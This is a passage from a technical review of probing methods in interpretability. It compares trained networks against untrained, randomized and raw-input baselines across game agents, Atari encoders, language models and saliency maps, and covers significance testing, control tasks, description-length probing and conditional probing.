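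Their main analysis avoids the problem. They probed every layer at checkpoints from the random starting weights through a million training steps, using the same positions from human games each time. Step 0 is the untrained baseline, and any later change in a probe's score must come from the weights. Many concepts emerged at about the same point early in training, when the program's choice of moves was also changing rapidly, and a second training run gave very similar results.

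### Predicting where a Sokoban agent will go

In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, investigated whether an agent plans ahead after learning the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of what its moves would do. For each square, their linear probes predicted whether the agent would step onto it again and from which direction, and whether it would push a box off it and in which direction.

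For the answer "never", the probe for the agent's steps reached an F1 of 0.987, and the baseline reached 0.929. The gap was far larger for the four directions. These figures are for the agent's second layer, with probes that take a 3-by-3 patch around the square as input.

| Label | Raw observation | Agent's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Agent never steps here again | 0.929 | 0.987 |
| Agent's direction, four labels | 0.330 to 0.353 | 0.861 to 0.868 |
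| No box ever leaves this square again | 0.966 | 0.996 |
| Box's direction, four labels | 0.398 to 0.425 | 0.931 to 0.938 |

The baseline for "never" is high mainly because the label is so common. A smaller baseline probe, whose only input was the square itself, predicted "never" almost everywhere. It therefore identified 99.8% of the "never" squares, and 83% of its "never" predictions were correct, giving an F1 of 0.905. Its F1 was zero for three of the four directions of the agent's steps. Bush and colleagues allow for the imbalance by averaging F1 over the labels.

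Their baseline probes the raw observation, not an untrained agent, so the gap includes whatever the architecture contributes. At every step, the agent applies three convolutional layers three times, and each layer passes information between neighbouring squares. The activations at one square can therefore reflect much of the board, while the baseline probe's input covers at most nine squares. When Bush and colleagues widened the probes to 5-by-5 and 7-by-7 patches, the baseline improved much more than the probe on the agent did. Some of the gap in the table therefore comes from how much of the board each probe can draw on.

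An untrained baseline needs care here because the labels describe the agent's own future behaviour. Bush and colleagues probed checkpoints from the first fifth of training and found that the concepts became readable early. But they had to collect new games and labels at each checkpoint, so the rising scores may partly reflect behaviour that is easier to predict. A cleaner test would run an untrained copy of the network on the trained agent's games and keep the trained agent's labels. The best evidence that the agent plans comes from their interventions. Adding the probes' direction vectors to the activations steered the agent and enabled it to solve puzzles it otherwise solved only with extra time to compute.

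### Same screens, different training

In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) kept the concepts and the architecture fixed and varied the training. They used the source code of 22 Atari games to find where each game stores facts such as the player's position, the ball's coordinates and the score. A convolutional network turned each screen into 256 numbers, and linear probes predicted these facts from those numbers. The table gives average F1 for six of the games.

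| Game | Always the most common value | Untrained network | Autoencoder | ST-DIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Berzerk | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Bowling | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Boxing | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Breakout | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Demon Attack | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.69 |

The autoencoder learns to compress each screen and rebuild its pixels. Anand and colleagues' method, ST-DIM, learns to recognise which screen comes next, partly by comparing small patches. In these six games, the trained autoencoder improves on random weights by at most 0.06, while ST-DIM improves on them by 0.10 to 0.48. In a seventh game, Freeway, the autoencoder scores 0.01, no better than always giving the most common value, while the untrained network scores 0.50.

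Anand and colleagues argue that training a network to reconstruct pixels does little to make it encode abstract facts about the game. A ball, for example, covers only a few pixels, so leaving it out hardly affects the quality of the picture. A small gap between trained and untrained networks can therefore mean that the training task did not require the concept, even when another task would have taught it to the same network.

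A probe can read some facts fairly well from an untrained network. In Breakout, 31 of the 35 labelled facts are about individual blocks, such as whether a given block still exists. Each block has a fixed place on the screen, so the colour at that spot shows whether the block is there. This may help explain the untrained network's score of 0.51, though blocks are only one of the four categories averaged to get that score. Anand and colleagues did not probe the raw pixels, which would have tested this explanation.

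### Latitude, longitude and year of death

The best-known probing claim about the real world comes from Gurnee and Tegmark's 2024 paper *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They fed the names of places and historical figures to Llama-2, a language model from Meta, and fitted linear probes to the activations at the end of each name. Depending on the model's size, R² was 0.88 to 0.91 for the coordinates of 39,585 places and 0.79 to 0.84 for the year of death of 37,539 people. They took these results as evidence that language models learn "the basic ingredients of a world model" rather than only superficial statistics.

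*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) applies the same probes to static word vectors, representing each name by the average of its words' vectors. The probes reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Static vectors record which words tend to appear together, and these patterns contain a good deal of information about geography. Names of places further east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "organising", while names of places further west have vectors closer to those of words like "ucla" and "purdue".

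*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) reported similar results before Gurnee and Tegmark's paper. Its probes predicted the coordinates of 3,527 cities and were scored by how much smaller their error was than with shuffled coordinates. A linear probe on Word2Vec's static vectors cut the error by 50%, more than for any language model tested except the large version of BERT (56%). With a hidden layer in the probe, Word2Vec did best, at 67%. The language models were small by later standards, and Llama-2's lead over static vectors is much clearer.

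Barenholtz also tried vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, which has one for each Wikipedia article. Places or people that share a name therefore have different vectors, so Paris in France can be distinguished from Paris in Texas, which an average of word vectors cannot do. The table covers the held-out names that have an article vector.

| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | R², year of death | Median error |
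|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| fastText, average of words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 km | 0.62 | 160 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Barenholtz concludes that the article vectors match Pythia, another language model, on coordinates. Their R² scores do match, but Pythia's median error is half as large. R² gives most weight to the largest errors, so Pythia must place the typical city much more accurately but make some very large errors. The article vectors also have an advantage because each one is already tied to a specific place, while a language model has to work out which place a name refers to.

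Country alone is enough to predict a place's coordinates with a high R². Using the average position for each place's country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than for any of the Llama-2 models. Barenholtz finds that most of Llama-2's lead over static vectors comes from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude is 0.35 for Llama-2 and 0.06 for GloVe.

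One of his checks suggests that this understates what Llama-2 represents. When he removed everything in the activations that a linear map could predict from the country and trained a new probe on the rest, the correlation within countries rose to 0.55. Fitting the large differences between countries had apparently made the original probe less accurate on the small ones within them.

The map interpretation has less support when probes are tested on regions left out of their training. When Barenholtz held out a whole continent, every representation predicted its coordinates worse than a constant guess would. With a whole historical period held out, R² was 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, but negative for the static vectors. The language models may therefore have something closer to a timeline than to a map, though the low R² values suggest it is weak.

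Static vectors are a raw-input baseline in the sense that no network processes the name, but they were themselves trained on billions of words. An untrained copy of Llama-2 would have random embeddings and could only exploit patterns in spelling, such as names that share an ending. Its score would presumably be much lower, so the gap between the trained and untrained models would be large. The dispute over geography is therefore about what the model learned from text, since hardly anyone doubts that it learned something.

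Barenholtz applied the same baseline to recent claims about internal states. To test whether language models represent emotions, researchers had used stories written under instructions not to name the emotion. On similar stories, averaged word vectors identified the right emotion out of twelve 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. A story about grief can still contain related words such as "funeral", so leaving out the emotion's name does not rule out an explanation based on vocabulary.

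### Which concepts have a large training gap

The game results fit the pattern Zhong and Andreas found in random transformers. The baseline is high for features that appear directly in the input, such as occupied Othello tiles, and lower for features that depend on several inputs together, such as the colour of a disc after a series of flips. It is also high when one label is far more common than the rest, as with the squares a Sokoban agent never revisits.

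A concept that is hard to compute from the input does not always have a large gap, because the network may not have learned it either. Bush and colleagues considered the possibility that their Sokoban agent plans by storing a list of upcoming actions. They probed a whole layer for the action it would take one to ten steps later and did only slightly better than with the raw observation. They rejected this hypothesis, since the agent seems to represent its plans as routes across squares. (Strictly, the result rules out only a list that a linear probe can read.)

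The size of the gap also depends on the form of the input. Bishops have the largest gap in Karvonen's table because his network has to track them through a list of moves. AlphaZero receives a grid showing where the bishops are, so a linear probe on the raw input would locate them perfectly, and training could not improve the score.

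## Choosing what to randomize and testing against it

An untrained copy is one of several baselines that a researcher can make by randomizing some part of a network. The researcher has to decide what to randomize, because the same probe score can give a large gap against one baseline and a small gap against another. Two random copies of a network also rarely get exactly the same score, so the researcher has to decide how many to compare with the trained network.

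### A catalogue of null models

The third column of the table gives what a researcher can credit if the trained network scores higher than the null model.

| Null model | What it keeps from the trained network | What a higher trained score reflects | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at step 0 | Architecture | All of training | The score depends on how the designer scaled the random weights |
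| All weights re-randomized, same mean and variance | Architecture and typical weight size | The learned pattern of the weights | Weight size is partly learned, but counts as baseline |
| Random blocks, trained embeddings | Embeddings | The layers above the embeddings | Anything the embeddings learned counts as baseline |
| One block reinitialized | All other blocks | That block | Information can bypass the random block |
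| Random rotation of one layer | All the information in the layer | Alignment of concepts with single units | It cannot change a linear probe's score |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Everything learned so far | Later training | The gap is small for anything the network learned early |
| Raw input | Nothing | Training and architecture together | Random layers alone may beat it |

The model's weights at step 0 are the most direct baseline for measuring what training changed. If the developer has not released them, a researcher can sample new ones using the same architecture and initialization settings. Another option is to replace the trained weights with random values that have the same mean and variance, usually matched separately for each weight matrix. This gives a different baseline because training changes the size of the weights as well as their pattern.

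The size of the random weights matters because larger weights can change how the network mixes its inputs. If they only made a layer's activations ten times larger, a linear probe could compensate by dividing its own weights by ten. For example, suppose a transformer has width 768, 64-dimensional queries and keys, and weights drawn with a standard deviation of 0.02, a common choice. How much one word attends to another depends on the dot product of the first word's query and the second word's key. If the inputs have a variance of one, each number in a query or key has a standard deviation of 0.02 × √768 ≈ 0.554. The attention scores, after the usual division by √64, have a standard deviation of 0.554² ≈ 0.307. A word whose score is one standard deviation above average then gets e^(2 × 0.307), or about 1.8, times as much attention as a word one standard deviation below. With weights twice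 as large, the scores are four times as large and the ratio is about 12.

A random transformer with small weights averages the words of a sentence almost evenly, while one with large weights concentrates on a few arbitrary words. Large weights in the blocks can also make their output much larger than the original embedding that the residual connections carry. Wieting and Kiela's random LSTM also did much worse when its weights were unusually large.

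Matching the trained weights' mean and variance rules out the possibility that the random copy did badly only because its weights were too large or too small. However, a Gaussian with the same variance will rarely produce the few very large weights that a trained network may have. Shuffling the trained weights, as Song and colleagues did with AlexNet, preserves these large values.

Hewitt and Manning kept the trained embeddings in their baseline. This suits a claim about what the layers compute from those embeddings, but the gap in probe performance between the trained model and the baseline then understates what the whole model has learned.

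Two units are enough to show how rotating AlexNet's activations could cut its detector count so sharply without affecting a linear probe. Suppose that unit a is +1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, while unit b is +1 or −1 regardless of the concept. Unit a alone identifies the concept perfectly. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives two new units, (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Each new unit is zero half the time, and the best threshold on either one is right in only 75% of cases. But the two add up to √2 × a, so a linear probe that reads both still scores 100%. The usual penalty on large probe weights does not change this, because a rotation leaves the length of the weight vector the same. (A penalty that favours probes with few non-zero weights would change it, since it treats single units as special.)

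### Checkpoints as baselines

McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero throughout its training, and researchers have done the same with language models. In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) retrained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, for a million updates and tested about 62 checkpoints. On grammatical labelling tasks such as part of speech, the linear probes made 97% of their improvement in the first 20% of the updates. Liu and colleagues tested factual and commonsense knowledge without probes, by having the model fill in blanks or compare sentences. The model acquired this knowledge more slowly, and on most of these tests it needed over half the training to reach 97% of its best score.

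If a researcher used the checkpoint at 200,000 updates as the baseline for part of speech, the gap would be close to zero, even though the earlier updates had raised the score considerably. Training does not always raise scores above their starting level. On one reasoning test, which requires choosing between words such as "always" and "never", RoBERTa scored highest with its random starting weights. A researcher who saw only that score might have mistaken it for evidence of knowledge.

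The curves also depend on the probe. In a pilot study by Liu and colleagues, probes with hidden layers scored much higher than linear ones even on randomly initialized RoBERTa, in some cases almost as high as they did on any checkpoint. Such probes leave little room for scores to rise with training, so Liu and colleagues used linear probes.

### The precedent from saliency maps

The best-known test that randomizes a network layer by layer concerns saliency maps instead of probes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) computed maps for trained image networks, replaced some of the weights with random numbers, and computed the maps again. A map that reflects what the network learned should change. In one version, they randomized more and more layers, from the output back to the input, which took 17 steps for the image classifier Inception v3. In the other,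 they randomized one layer at a time and left the rest trained.

Randomizing the network's weights changed the maps produced by the plain gradient and by GradCAM. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, gave almost the same maps even when all the weights were random. An edge detector, which uses no network, produces similar pictures. Drawing the random weights from a uniform distribution instead of a truncated normal one did not change the results.

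For some methods the outcome depended on how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. Integrated gradients, for example, roughly multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, so the outline of a bird remains visible even if the gradient is noise. The maps stayed similar when the comparison ignored the signs of their values, but the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized when the signs were included.

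Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can also decide the outcome. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a good map highlights the digit, but a random network's map may do the same. They therefore built tasks in which a good map should look different from a random network's. In one, the network had to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, it saw two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. On these tasks, Guided Backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks.

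Their examples are evidence against rejecting Guided Backpropagation in all cases, but on ordinary photographs its maps still barely depend on the network's weights. Similarly, probe results depend little on the weights when the labels closely follow the input, such as labels for whether an Othello tile is occupied.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that a map of pure noise would pass the randomization check with an excellent score, because two noise maps have almost nothing in common. This may explain why noisy gradient maps did so well. Binder and colleagues also blurred the regions that each map marked as important and measured how far the network's prediction fell. Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient on this test. They report that *Investigating sanity checks for saliency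 maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the same method can perform very differently when the model and task change.

The objection about noise does not apply to probe comparisons, because a trained network passes only if it scores higher than its random copies, and noise in the activations lowers a probe's score.

However, Binder and colleagues also show that randomizing weights can leave much of a network's behaviour intact, and this does affect probes. They reinitialized one convolution near the output of ResNet-34, an image network with residual connections. The network's scores for 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones, because the residual connection carried the signal past the random weights. Large activations also tend to stay influential when they pass through random weights. If a unit receives two groups with the same number of activations,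 and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other, then by their theorem the smaller activations have at most about a 3% chance of contributing more.

A probe placed just after a reinitialized block may therefore score nearly as well as before, because it can still use what earlier blocks computed. That score would be misleading if the block's own contribution happened to duplicate information that was already available. A probe further up may instead score badly for reasons that have little to do with the concept, because the later blocks now receive inputs unlike any from training.

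Binder and colleagues conclude that the saliency test can show whether randomization has an effect, but not which of two methods that pass is better. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a yes-or-no test with a known false-alarm rate for interpretability methods, including probes.

### A p-value from random networks

For a probe, a researcher trains it on the network of interest and on B random copies, and counts how many copies score at least as high. The Monte Carlo p-value is

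p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high) / (B + 1).

If 3 of 100 random copies match or beat the trained network, p is (3 + 1)/(100 + 1), or 0.040. Adding one to the top and bottom counts the trained network as one more draw. If it were no different from the B random copies, every rank among the B + 1 scores would be equally likely, apart from ties. A p-value of 0.05 or less would then occur at most 5% of the time. This holds for any B, and the scores do not have to be normally distributed.

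The null model still has to suit the claim. If the copies are made by random rotation and the probe is linear, every copy would in principle score the same as the original, so p would always be 1.

With B copies, p can't be smaller than 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 copies and 0.0099 for 100. Either is low enough for a single test at the 5% level, but researchers usually test every layer. The smaller BERT has 13 places to probe, its embeddings and 12 layers. With 13 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹³, or 49%.

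The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/13 = 0.00385. With B random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1). For 100 copies this is 0.0099, so no layer can pass, however well its probe does. Passing requires at least 259 copies. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tested each layer using 100 copies, and some layers passed, so the paper evidently did not apply this correction at the 5% level.

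Two remedies do not require 159 more random networks. The first is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the layers that pass. At the same 5% level, layers with p = 0.0099 would pass if at least three of the 13 reached that value, since 3 × 0.05/13 is 0.0115. A researcher could also compare the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random copy. This needs only 100 copies and gives one p-value for the whole network, but it does not show which layers are responsible.

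### Sentiment, parts of speech and places

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* first analyzes a completely random BERT without these precautions. It correlates the sentiment of 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews with the main directions of variation in each layer's activations, and some of the correlations have p-values below 0.05. A probe trained on the random activations also predicts sentiment better than chance. A correction for multiple comparisons would remove the significant correlations but not the probe's result.

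The paper then ran its test on three concepts, each with 100 random copies and tenfold cross-validation, which uses every example once as test data.

| Concept | Network | Labelled data | What the null model randomizes | Layers above the null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | BERT | 1,000 IMDb sentences | All weights | None |
| Part of speech | BERT | 500 news sentences | All weights | Middle layers only |
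| Latitude and longitude | Pythia-160m | Place names | Blocks, but not embeddings | Final layers |

For sentiment, every layer of trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none scored significantly better than the random copies at the 5% level. This means that for each layer, at least five of the 100 random networks scored as high as the trained one. The difference between trained and random networks grew clearly in the later layers, though.

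This result is surprising because Wieting and Kiela's encoders did much worse on sentiment with random word vectors. The random copies of BERT also have random embeddings, so training should have given BERT some advantage. The small sample may have hidden that advantage. Each probe learned from only 900 sentences and used 768 activations, enough to fit almost any labelling of those sentences perfectly. Its accuracy on new sentences could then depend heavily on which 900 it learned from.

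The researchers averaged the activations over each sentence, which may also have hidden part of the trained network's advantage. In a random network, this average probably works much like a scrambled word count, which can make the baseline strong because word counts are already a good guide to whether a review is positive. In trained BERT, averaging may blur information about phrases such as "not bad", so the score may be lower than it would be with another way of summarising the sentence.

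Statistical power, the chance of detecting a real difference, depends on how much the scores vary by luck. At an accuracy of about 70%, a test on 1,000 sentences has a sampling error of roughly 1.4 percentage points, so it could easily miss a training gap of two points. With 10,000 sentences, the error would be about 0.5 points. Adding random copies would not help much, because a larger B allows smaller p-values but does not reduce the overlap between the trained network's score and the random networks' scores.

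For part of speech, the probes read each word separately. Trained BERT did best in its middle layers, and only those layers scored above the null model. Its advantage over random copies was much smaller than its advantage over always guessing the most common label. This fits Zhang and Bowman's results for random LSTMs.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that the other layers may still contain information about parts of speech. Much of that information is available from the word embeddings and survives the random layers, so the null model also scores high. Failing the test means only that the probe could not read the concept detectably better from the trained layer than from random ones. The paper suggests comparing this case with a concept that a linear probe cannot read from the words themselves.

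The third experiment used Pythia-160m, a much smaller language model than Llama-2, to repeat part of Gurnee and Tegmark's study. The researchers averaged the activations over each place name and used the average to predict the place's coordinates. The trained embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, not far below the lowest score Barenholtz got from static word vectors. Passing the same embeddings through random blocks lowered the R² to about 0.38 at the last layer. The trained blocks did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was statistically clear by the final layers (Z of about 25).

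Z measures the gap in standard deviations, so for a slight improvement to reach a Z of 25, the random copies must have scored almost identically. A Z of 25 still gets around the limit on p-values, because at most 1/(1 + 25²), or 0.16%, of any distribution lies 25 or more standard deviations above its mean. That is below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.385%, provided that 100 copies give a good estimate of the mean and standard deviation.

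The paper concludes that Pythia learns to encode space beyond what its embeddings contain. The comparison with random blocks does not establish this, because random blocks lose information. If the trained blocks had passed the embeddings on unchanged, R² would have stayed at 0.45 and still beaten the null model by 0.07. The trained blocks' score also has to exceed 0.45 to show that they add something. The embeddings are themselves a product of training, so this experiment is not evidence against the claim that Pythia as a whole learned geography from text.

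### One trained network and many random ones

All three experiments compared 100 random networks with a single trained one, so a small p-value is evidence about one set of trained weights on one set of labelled examples. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) notes that even high-level findings about a model can change with the random seed of its training run. To generalise to BERT's training procedure, a researcher would need several models trained from different seeds.

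Variation between examples takes less computation to measure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends bootstrapping, or repeating the analysis on random resamples of the data, and notes that researchers can reuse stored activations. The resulting confidence interval for the training gap is especially useful when a layer fails the test. If the gap is 0 points and the interval runs from −1 to 1, training probably made little difference to the probe. If the gap is 3 points and the interval runs from −2 to 8, the experiment was too small to determine whether training made a difference.

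## Measuring how much the probe learns from its labels

The baselines so far change the network but not the probe. Several other methods leave the network unchanged and measure how much of the task a flexible probe learns from its labels.

### Random tags for every word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave their probes a second task that no language model could have learned. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, they drew one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, in roughly the proportions of the real data, and assigned it to every occurrence of the word. "Dog", for example, might be tagged as a preposition. The sentences, activations and possible answers stayed the same.

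A probe can do well on this control task only by recognising each word in the activations and memorising its tag. It has to guess the tags of words that were not in its training set, so the best possible score is the share of test words that appeared in training, plus chance accuracy on the others. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table covers probes on the first layer of ELMo.

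| Probe | Weights in the probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 46,000 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 1,069,000 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 10,700 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the linear probe raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. Cutting that layer to 10 units barely lowered accuracy on the real tags, so most of the larger probe's capacity was unnecessary for that task. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain such probes, did not help, and selectivity fell slightly to 4.1.

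Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorised its answers. Hewitt and Liang found a hint of what a larger probe's extra capacity does by comparing its errors with a linear probe's. In names like "Environmental Systems Co.", the larger probe often mislabelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun, a mistake the linear probe made much less often. They suggest that the larger probe itself combined separate signs that the word was plural and that it was part of a name.

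Selectivities for different tasks are not comparable, because some control tasks are easier than others. One real task is to predict which word each word in a sentence depends on. Its control task gives each word one of three rules, which attach every occurrence of the word to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control task, so its selectivity was negative, but parsing is also harder than learning one of three rules for each word.

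Hewitt and Liang also tested an untrained recurrent layer on top of ELMo's trained word embeddings. These are the linear probe's scores, with the control accuracy calculated from the other two columns.

| Network | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random BiLSTM on ELMo's embeddings | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

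ELMo's second layer beats the random layer by 0.3 points of accuracy but by 10.8 points of selectivity. Hewitt and Liang argue that a probe on the second layer cannot rely as much on word identity, so its accuracy must come from something the network learned. This is plausible, but 10.5 of the 10.8 points come from the random tags being harder to predict. A layer can therefore gain selectivity by making words harder to identify, even if parts of speech become no easier to predict.

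A selectivity of 20.6 with an untrained recurrent layer also means that high selectivity cannot replace an untrained baseline. The control task detects only memorisation of single words, so it would miss a probe that memorises combinations of neighbouring words, as Zhang and Bowman suspected their probes on random LSTMs did.

### Counting the bits needed to send the labels

Zhang and Bowman found that training the probe on only 1% of the labels widened the gap between trained and untrained networks, which leaves open how many labels a fair comparison should use. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combine the results from many label quantities into one number.

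Imagine that Alice and Bob both have a network's activations for n words, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send the labels to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both had the same probe, a label to which the probe gives probability p would take −log₂ p bits to send, which is one bit when p is 1/2 and about 0.014 bits when p is 0.99. The total over all labels is the quantity researchers minimise when they train a classifier.

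Bob does not have the trained probe, however, and sending its weights would also take bits. The online code avoids this by having both of them train the same probe as the labels arrive:

1. They agree on the probe's design, its random starting weights and the training procedure.
2. Alice sends the first t₁ labels without a probe. With K possible labels, this costs t₁ log₂ K bits.
3. Both train a probe on those labels. Because they follow the same procedure, they get identical probes.
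4. Alice uses the probe to encode the next block of labels, and both retrain on everything sent so far. They repeat this until Bob has all the labels.

If pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels gives to the whole of the next block, and S is the number of blocks, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − (log₂ p₁ + log₂ p₂ + … + log₂ pₛ₋₁).

Voita and Titov start with 0.1% of the data and roughly double the amount at each step.

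The code is longer when a probe needs more labels, because each block sent before the probe predicts well takes more bits. Suppose there are 1,600 yes-or-no labels, sent in blocks that end at 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600. The first 100 labels take 1 bit each. On one network, the probe assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct label once it has seen those 100, so each remaining label takes 0.152 bits and the total is 100 + 1,500 × 0.152, or 328 bits. On another network, the probe does no better than a coin flip until it has seen 800 labels and then reaches the same 0.9, so the total is 800 + 800 × 0.152, or about 922 bits. The second code is nearly three times as long, even though the final probes are equally good.

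Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a copy that kept the trained word embeddings but had random matrices in every layer above them. The table gives figures for the first layer above the embeddings, with the trained network's figure first in each pair. Each ratio is the random network's figure divided by the trained network's.

| Task | Accuracy | Ratio of errors | Online code, kilobits | Ratio of code lengths |
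|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8% / 95.7% | 2.0 | 192 / 294 | 1.5 |
| Type of phrase | 86.4% / 77.6% | 1.6 | 570 / 1,081 | 1.9 |
| Grammatical relation | 94.0% / 90.3% | 1.6 | 74 / 106 | 1.4 |
| Type of named entity | 95.0% / 93.5% | 1.3 | 27 / 35 | 1.3 |
| Semantic role (who did what) | 91.9% / 84.4% | 1.9 | 212 / 365 | 1.7 |
| Do two phrases refer to the same thing? | 92.9% / 90.7% | 1.3 | 51 / 65 | 1.3 |
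| Relation between two nouns | 75.2% / 69.1% | 1.2 | 8.8 / 11.8 | 1.3 |

Voita and Titov present description length as revealing differences that accuracy misses, but much of this apparent benefit comes from comparing a ratio of code lengths with a difference between two accuracies near 100%. For parts of speech, the probe on the random network is 2.1 points less accurate than the probe on the trained network, and its code is 50% longer. But it also makes twice as many errors, so the ratio between the error counts is larger than the ratio between the code lengths. Across the seven tasks, the two ratios are usually close.

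The better argument for description length is that it is more stable than accuracy across random seeds. With one seed, part-of-speech accuracy was 97.48% for ELMo's first layer and 97.31% for its second. With another, it was 97.38% for the first layer and 97.48% for the second. The first layer had a clearly shorter code length with all five seeds.

Description length also distinguished the real tags from the control task's random ones better than accuracy did. On ELMo's embedding layer, a probe with two hidden layers was 93.7% accurate on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones. Accuracy was higher on the random tags because they depend only on the word, while the real ones partly depend on context that the embeddings lack. But encoding the random tags took 302 kilobits, compared with 173 for the real ones, because the probe had to learn each word's random tag separately.

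Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights along with the labels and uses fewer bits for weights whose exact values matter little. Training with this code also prunes unneeded units. For the first layer of ELMo, the probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

They report that the two codes agree. The codes do mostly agree on whether the trained or the random network is better, but they differ on how much random layers help. For phrase types, going from the embeddings to random layers and then to trained layers shortens the online code from 1,149 to 1,081 and then to 570 kilobits, so the random layers account for 12% of the total saving. The variational code goes from 1,181 to 877 to 603 kilobits, and the random layers account for 53%. A researcher dividing credit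 between architecture and training would get very different answers from the two codes.

### Information that the baseline lacks

Subtracting a baseline's score from the network's can also hide what the network has learned. *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* describes a sentence in which "record" appears once as a noun and once as a verb. A probe on static word embeddings gives both occurrences the same tag and gets 75% of the words right. A second representation encodes a word's part of speech only when it differs from that word's usual one, and is zero otherwise. A probe on this representation gets 25%. Subtracting the embeddings' score gives −50 points, although the second representation supplies exactly the information the embeddings lack.

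Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the probe both at once. If B is the baseline, φ the network's activations and [B; φ] the two lists of numbers joined end to end, they measure

Perf([B; φ]) − Perf([B; 0]),

where Perf is the probe's score and the zeros fill the space that the activations would occupy. In the "record" example, the probe with both inputs gets everything right, so the result is 100 − 75, or 25 points.

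The measure has a meaning in terms of usable information. Let H(Y | B) be the average number of bits of uncertainty about the label Y that remain for the best probe in a chosen family when it has B as input. The information that φ adds is then

I(φ → Y | B) = H(Y | B) − H(Y | B, φ).

In theory this is never negative, because a probe can always give the new inputs weights of zero.

Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes throughout, with ELMo's word embeddings as the baseline. The table shows usable information in bits, calculated first by subtracting the embeddings' score and then by conditioning on the embeddings.

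| Property | Layer 1, subtracted | Layer 2, subtracted | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entity | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For parts of speech, conditioning on the embeddings halves the first layer's advantage over the second, from 0.04 bits to 0.02. Much of that advantage had come from information already in the embeddings that the second layer had partly lost. This supports Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that word identity distorts comparisons between layers, though the first layer remains slightly ahead.

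The effect was clearer in RoBERTa, which has twelve layers above its embeddings. Subtracting the baseline made information about parts of speech appear to fade in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information available from the embeddings faded, while the information the network had added persisted much deeper. Conditioning made little difference for named entities or sentiment.

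The sentiment row shows roughly how large the measurement error is. A probe with both inputs can ignore the embeddings, so the conditional figure should never be lower than the subtracted one. For the first layer, however, the conditional figure is 0.17 bits and the subtracted one is 0.18, so differences of 0.01 bits are too small to interpret.

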